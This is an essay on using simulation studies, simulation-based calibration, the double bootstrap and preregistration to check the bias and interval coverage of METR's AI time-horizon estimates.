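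It also helps to fit a competing method, such as the logistic curve with a common slope, to the same datasets. Coverage has a benchmark of 95%, but a spread of 0.6 log units is hard to judge without another method's spread for comparison. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* suggests deciding in advance what performance would be acceptable. Here, acceptable performance might mean a bias below 10%, coverage of at least 92%, and failures in fewer than 1% of datasets.

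### Five kinds of simulated data

| Data-generating mechanism | Example of a bad result | What the analyst would change |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted curve | Horizons are 20% too long on average | The code |
| A curve of another shape | Horizons are off by more than 25% | The fitted curve, or the decision to publish only one |
| Correlated attempts | Coverage is 85% | The resampling, and the number of attempts per task |
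| Noisy task lengths | Horizons are too long for strong AI models | The budget for timing people on long tasks |
| Two equally capable AI models | The newer one often seems far ahead | The rule for announcing a lead |

Simulating data from the fitted curve is the best way to test the code but a poor way to test the intervals. METR's intervals describe how much the horizon would vary with a new set of tasks, but under the fitted curve all tasks of the same length are equally hard. The intervals should therefore be too wide for the simulated data, and coverage near 100% would not indicate a fault or show that the intervals are reliable.

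The second kind of data could be simulated from a curve like Nguyen and Fithian's, which is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Simulating from a flexible curve requires no extra fitting, so two of METR's reasons for not fitting one, the small number of tasks and the longer running time, don't apply.

The third kind needs a realistic correlation between attempts at the same task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried a model in which each task has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution around the curve with variance 0.1 × p(1 − p), which amounts to a correlation of 0.1. At a predicted success rate of 50%, six attempts would all succeed or all fail on 9% of tasks. For GPT-5, the real share was about two thirds, and reproducing it takes a correlation of about 0.7.

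Part of this variation should be common to all tasks in a family, because METR's bootstrap resamples families first. An analyst could estimate the family's share from the real results. If the correlation is 0.7, running four attempts per task instead of eight would increase the variance by only about 5%, and METR could use the savings to add new tasks.

To simulate noisy task lengths, the study can generate an AI model's successes from each task's true length but give the pipeline a length with error added. METR's noise measurements give the size of the errors, which is divided by √n for a task with n successful timings. The recorded lengths already contain errors that make them too spread out, so they need an adjustment before they can serve as the true lengths. For example, if the recorded log lengths of estimated tasks had a standard deviation of 2 and their errors had a standard deviation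 of 1.05, the true log lengths would have a standard deviation of √(2² − 1.05²) ≈ 1.7. A variant could make the recorded lengths of hard tasks systematically too short. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this bias, but a simulation could show how large it would have to be to matter.

In the last kind of dataset, an old and a new AI model have the same true horizon and attempt the same tasks. If each log horizon has a standard error of 0.64, about what METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies, the new model's estimated horizon will be at least twice the old one's in 22% of datasets if their errors are independent, and in 14% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. METR bootstraps each AI model separately, so its published intervals don't account for this correlation. If false leads turn out to be common, the remedy is to refit both AI models on the same resampled tasks in each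 bootstrap replicate and publish an interval for the ratio of their horizons.

These problems can also occur together. Morris and colleagues describe how to look for interactions with little computation, by varying one factor at a time, predicting the result of the combination, and then simulating it. If another curve shape adds 0.1 to the log horizon and noisy lengths add 0.3, we would expect the two together to make horizons about 49% too long. A very different result would mean that the two problems interact and that the study needs more conditions.

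### What counts as the true horizon

If the simulated data come from the kind of curve being fitted, the true horizon is one of the generating parameters. If they come from another kind of curve, "true horizon" could mean either the task length at which the true success rate is 50% or the value that the estimator approaches as the number of tasks grows. These two values can be quite different.

Suppose an AI model succeeds at 95% of 6-minute tasks, 65% of 6-hour tasks and 50% of 10-hour tasks, and the suite contains only the first two lengths. The logistic curve through those two points has a slope of

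(2.94 − 0.62) / ln 60 = 0.57,

where 2.94 and 0.62 are the log-odds of 95% and 65%. It crosses 50% at 6 × exp(0.62/0.57) ≈ 18 hours. If the analyst takes 18 hours as the truth, the estimator looks almost unbiased. Against the real figure of 10 hours, it is nearly 80% too high, and additional tasks of the same two lengths would not help.

The study should use 10 hours as the true horizon, because METR defines the horizon by the chance of success and readers understand it that way. The 18-hour figure is still worth computing, by fitting the production model to one very large simulated dataset. The gap between 10 and 18 hours comes from the shape of the curve, and any remaining bias comes from having too few tasks. A larger suite of the same kind would reduce only that remaining bias.

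For an 80% horizon, the true value should be the marginal horizon, which is the task length at which the success rate averaged over tasks is 80%. If the log-odds of success vary between tasks of the same length with a standard deviation of 1.5, and fall with log task length at a slope of 0.8, the marginal 80% horizon is only about half the horizon for tasks of typical difficulty. The analyst has to compute it by averaging over simulated tasks rather than taking it directly from the model's parameters.

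### The cost of checking a bootstrap

METR's intervals come from a bootstrap, so measuring their coverage requires running a bootstrap inside every replicate. With 1,000 replicates and 1,000 resamples in each, one condition takes a million fits. That is more than three times the roughly 300,000 fits METR needs to reproduce its whole pipeline.

The first four kinds of data at three horizons make 12 conditions. The comparison of two AI models adds three more, each needing twice as many fits. The total is 18 million fits, 60 times as many as in METR's pipeline. If fitting a logistic curve takes five milliseconds, that is 25 hours on a single processor core, so computing time is hardly an obstacle. A Bayesian model that takes ten minutes to fit would need 125 core-days for the same 18,000 simulated results, even though it produces its own intervals and needs no bootstrap.

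There are several ways to reduce the cost:

- Use 199 resamples instead of 1,000, and take the fifth lowest and fifth highest estimates as the ends of the interval. Each end becomes noisier, by about 0.2 standard errors, but if the bootstrap works well the average coverage is still 95%. The total falls to 3.6 million fits.
- Measure failures, bias and spread in all 15 conditions first, which takes 18,000 fits. Then run the bootstrap only where the estimates themselves are acceptable.
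- Start each bootstrap fit at the estimate from the full dataset, which is still a practical start.
- Draw a single resample in each replicate and pool the 1,000 differences between the resampled and original estimates into one common bootstrap distribution. This takes only 2,000 fits per condition, but it assumes that the bootstrap distribution is nearly the same for every dataset. Interval widths for strong AI models vary a great deal, so for them it is only a rough screen.

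### Runs that fail

Some resamples and simulated datasets will have no usable horizon. An AI model might succeed at every task, or the fitted slope might be zero or negative. The analyst needs a rule for these cases before seeing any results.

For example, a famous rule of thumb says that a logistic regression needs at least ten events, meaning cases with the rarer outcome, for every predictor. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) reports that the simulation study behind the rule has more than 8,000 citations. Later research found that the study's results depended on how it had treated datasets with perfect separation, which are more common when events are few.

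Suppose the pipeline fails on 10% of datasets, and its intervals contain the true horizon in 94% of the others. Dropping the failures gives 94% coverage. Counting each failure as a miss gives 84.6%, and counting it as an unbounded interval, which contains every possible horizon, gives 94.6%. Treating failures as unbounded intervals is defensible because a failed fit leaves the horizon unknown, but only if the study also reports how many intervals were unbounded, so that users know how often the pipeline fails to give them a usable one.

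When a study compares several methods, dropping a dataset because one of them failed also changes the results of the others. Pawel and colleagues reanalysed a study of seven methods for combining published research. In one setting, where the true effect was zero, two of the methods needed statistically significant results to work and failed on 77% of datasets. A standard method that never failed found a false effect about 2% of the time across all datasets. Among the 21% of datasets on which every method worked, it did so about 7% of the time, because those datasets contained more significant results.

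The same could happen if METR compared its logistic curve with a flexible one that doesn't always cross 50%. It would be better for the pipeline to use the logistic curve whenever the flexible one doesn't cross, and for the study to evaluate this whole procedure. Pawel and colleagues consider such a replacement suitable for studies of how methods are used in practice. They caution that the results then describe a mixture of two methods, so the study should also report how each method performs on the datasets where it works.

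### Simulation-based calibration

For a Bayesian model, the natural counterpart of the simulation check draws new generating parameters for every replicate. Talts and colleagues developed the current form of this method, simulation-based calibration, in 2018. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, describe the procedure and extend it:

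1. Draw parameter values from the prior, the distribution that expresses what the model assumes before seeing data.
2. Simulate a dataset from those values.
3. Fit the model and take, for example, 99 roughly independent draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 are below the true value. This count is the rank, from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat many times and plot the ranks.

If the program is correct, all ranks are equally likely, because for any dataset the true value and the posterior draws follow the same distribution. With 1,000 datasets and 20 bins, each bin should contain about 50 ranks. If the posterior's standard deviation is 20% too small, the true value ranks near the top or bottom of the draws too often, and the first and last bins contain about 94 ranks each.

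The original version can miss a program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. The true value also came from the prior, so the ranks are still uniform. Modrák and colleagues fix this by ranking quantities that also depend on the data, especially the likelihood. On a test of 100 questions with a uniform prior for accuracy, the true accuracy would have a higher likelihood than about 94% of the prior draws on average, instead of the 50% expected from a correct program, so the error would be obvious.

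Simulation-based calibration would suit the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months under exponential growth, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. It could show whether the program computes such intervals correctly over the whole range of the prior, not only near 4.3 months. It would not show that the interval has 95% coverage at each doubling time, because it checks coverage only on average over the prior. It also could not help to choose between exponential and faster growth, because, as Modrák and colleagues say, the method cannot detect a difference between the model and the process behind the real data.

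### The double bootstrap

A simulation study can show that intervals are too narrow without correcting them. The double bootstrap estimates a correction from the real data:

1. Resample the real results to make an artificial dataset, and treat the original estimate as the truth.
2. Bootstrap the artificial dataset in the usual way, and record whether its interval contains the original estimate.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times to estimate the coverage.
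4. Find the nominal level at which the estimated coverage is 95%, and use that level for the real interval.

If nominal 95% intervals have 88% coverage only because they are too narrow by a constant factor, the analyst should report nominal 98.7% intervals instead.

The correction depends on how the first step resamples the data. In the earlier example of a plain average over 79 families with independent attempts, METR's three-level resampling made the intervals 1.6 times too wide. If the first step also used it, the artificial datasets would vary too much, and the intervals would seem only 1.3 times too wide. Correcting by that factor would lower coverage from 99.8% to about 98%, still above the intended 95%. Resampling whole families in the first step, with their tasks and attempts intact, avoids this.

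A double bootstrap with 1,000 resamples at each level takes about a million fits for each AI model. Checking by simulation that the correction works would take a billion fits per condition, or 40 million with 200 resamples at each level. The double bootstrap also cannot correct an error in the curve's shape. In the example with horizons of 10 and 18 hours, it would produce a well-calibrated interval for 18 hours rather than 10.

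### Coverage on held-out results

Real results that the analyst set aside can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. Bulut's 24 repeated agent runs, for instance, exposed intervals with only 58% coverage. Nobody knows the true horizon of a real AI model, but two random halves of the task families should give the same horizon apart from sampling error. The analyst can estimate the horizon and its standard error from each half and check whether

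|log h₁ − log h₂| ≤ 1.96 √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

This should hold about 95% of the time. With the 26 AI models that Nguyen and Fithian analysed and 1,000 resamples for each half, one split takes 52,000 fits. The test is imprecise. Even if the AI models' errors were independent, success for 25 of the 26 would be consistent with a true coverage from 81% to 99%. The real uncertainty is larger because all the AI models attempt the same tasks.

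Both halves also share some errors. If the curve has the wrong shape, both can give an estimate of 18 hours when the true horizon is 10. The analyst should therefore also check the curve's predictions against results on held-out tasks near the estimated horizon, where the success rate should be about 50%. In the example, the AI model would succeed at fewer than half of the 18-hour tasks, if the suite contained any. METR's comparison of curves already scores predictions for held-out families, but an average score over all task lengths can hide an error near the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, particularly as benchmarks grow to include longer tasks.

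### Preregistration and reporting

Simulated data take little effort to generate, so an analyst can easily add a condition, drop one or change a threshold after seeing the results. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) argues that undisclosed changes like these lead to overoptimistic conclusions, and recommends registering the protocol in advance.

Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study*, expect preregistration to benefit studies of mature methods more than first tests of new ones. This makes sense because early simulations exist mainly to find out what goes wrong. METR's pipeline is mature enough to benefit, and its maintainers have an interest in a good result, which is another reason to preregister.

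The Center for Open Science's *Introducing the Simulation Studies Preregistration Template* announced the addition of a template based on ADEMP to the centre's collection. An analyst could run the simulation first and register it afterwards, so the template's text on Overleaf suggests tying the random-number seed to a future event, such as a lottery draw. This proves that the final run came after the registration, but the analyst could still have tried other seeds beforehand. With enough replicates the seed hardly affects the results, so the analyst could still have used those earlier runs to choose a design that gives a favourable answer.

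Simulation studies are often poorly reported. Pawel and colleagues reviewed 482 simulation studies from four journals. Only 23% mentioned failed runs, 19% stated how often they occurred, and 14% explained how they handled them. Code was available for 47%. In the psychology survey of 100 studies, 8% justified the number of replicates, 77% did not report Monte Carlo uncertainty, and 64% did not provide code.

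Pawel and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failures for every method and condition, even when it is zero, because otherwise readers can't tell whether there were no failures or nobody checked. For the time-horizon study, that means a table with 15 rows. Morris and colleagues also recommend storing the state of the random-number generator at the start of each replicate. If replicate 412 fails, the analyst can recreate that dataset exactly and find out why.
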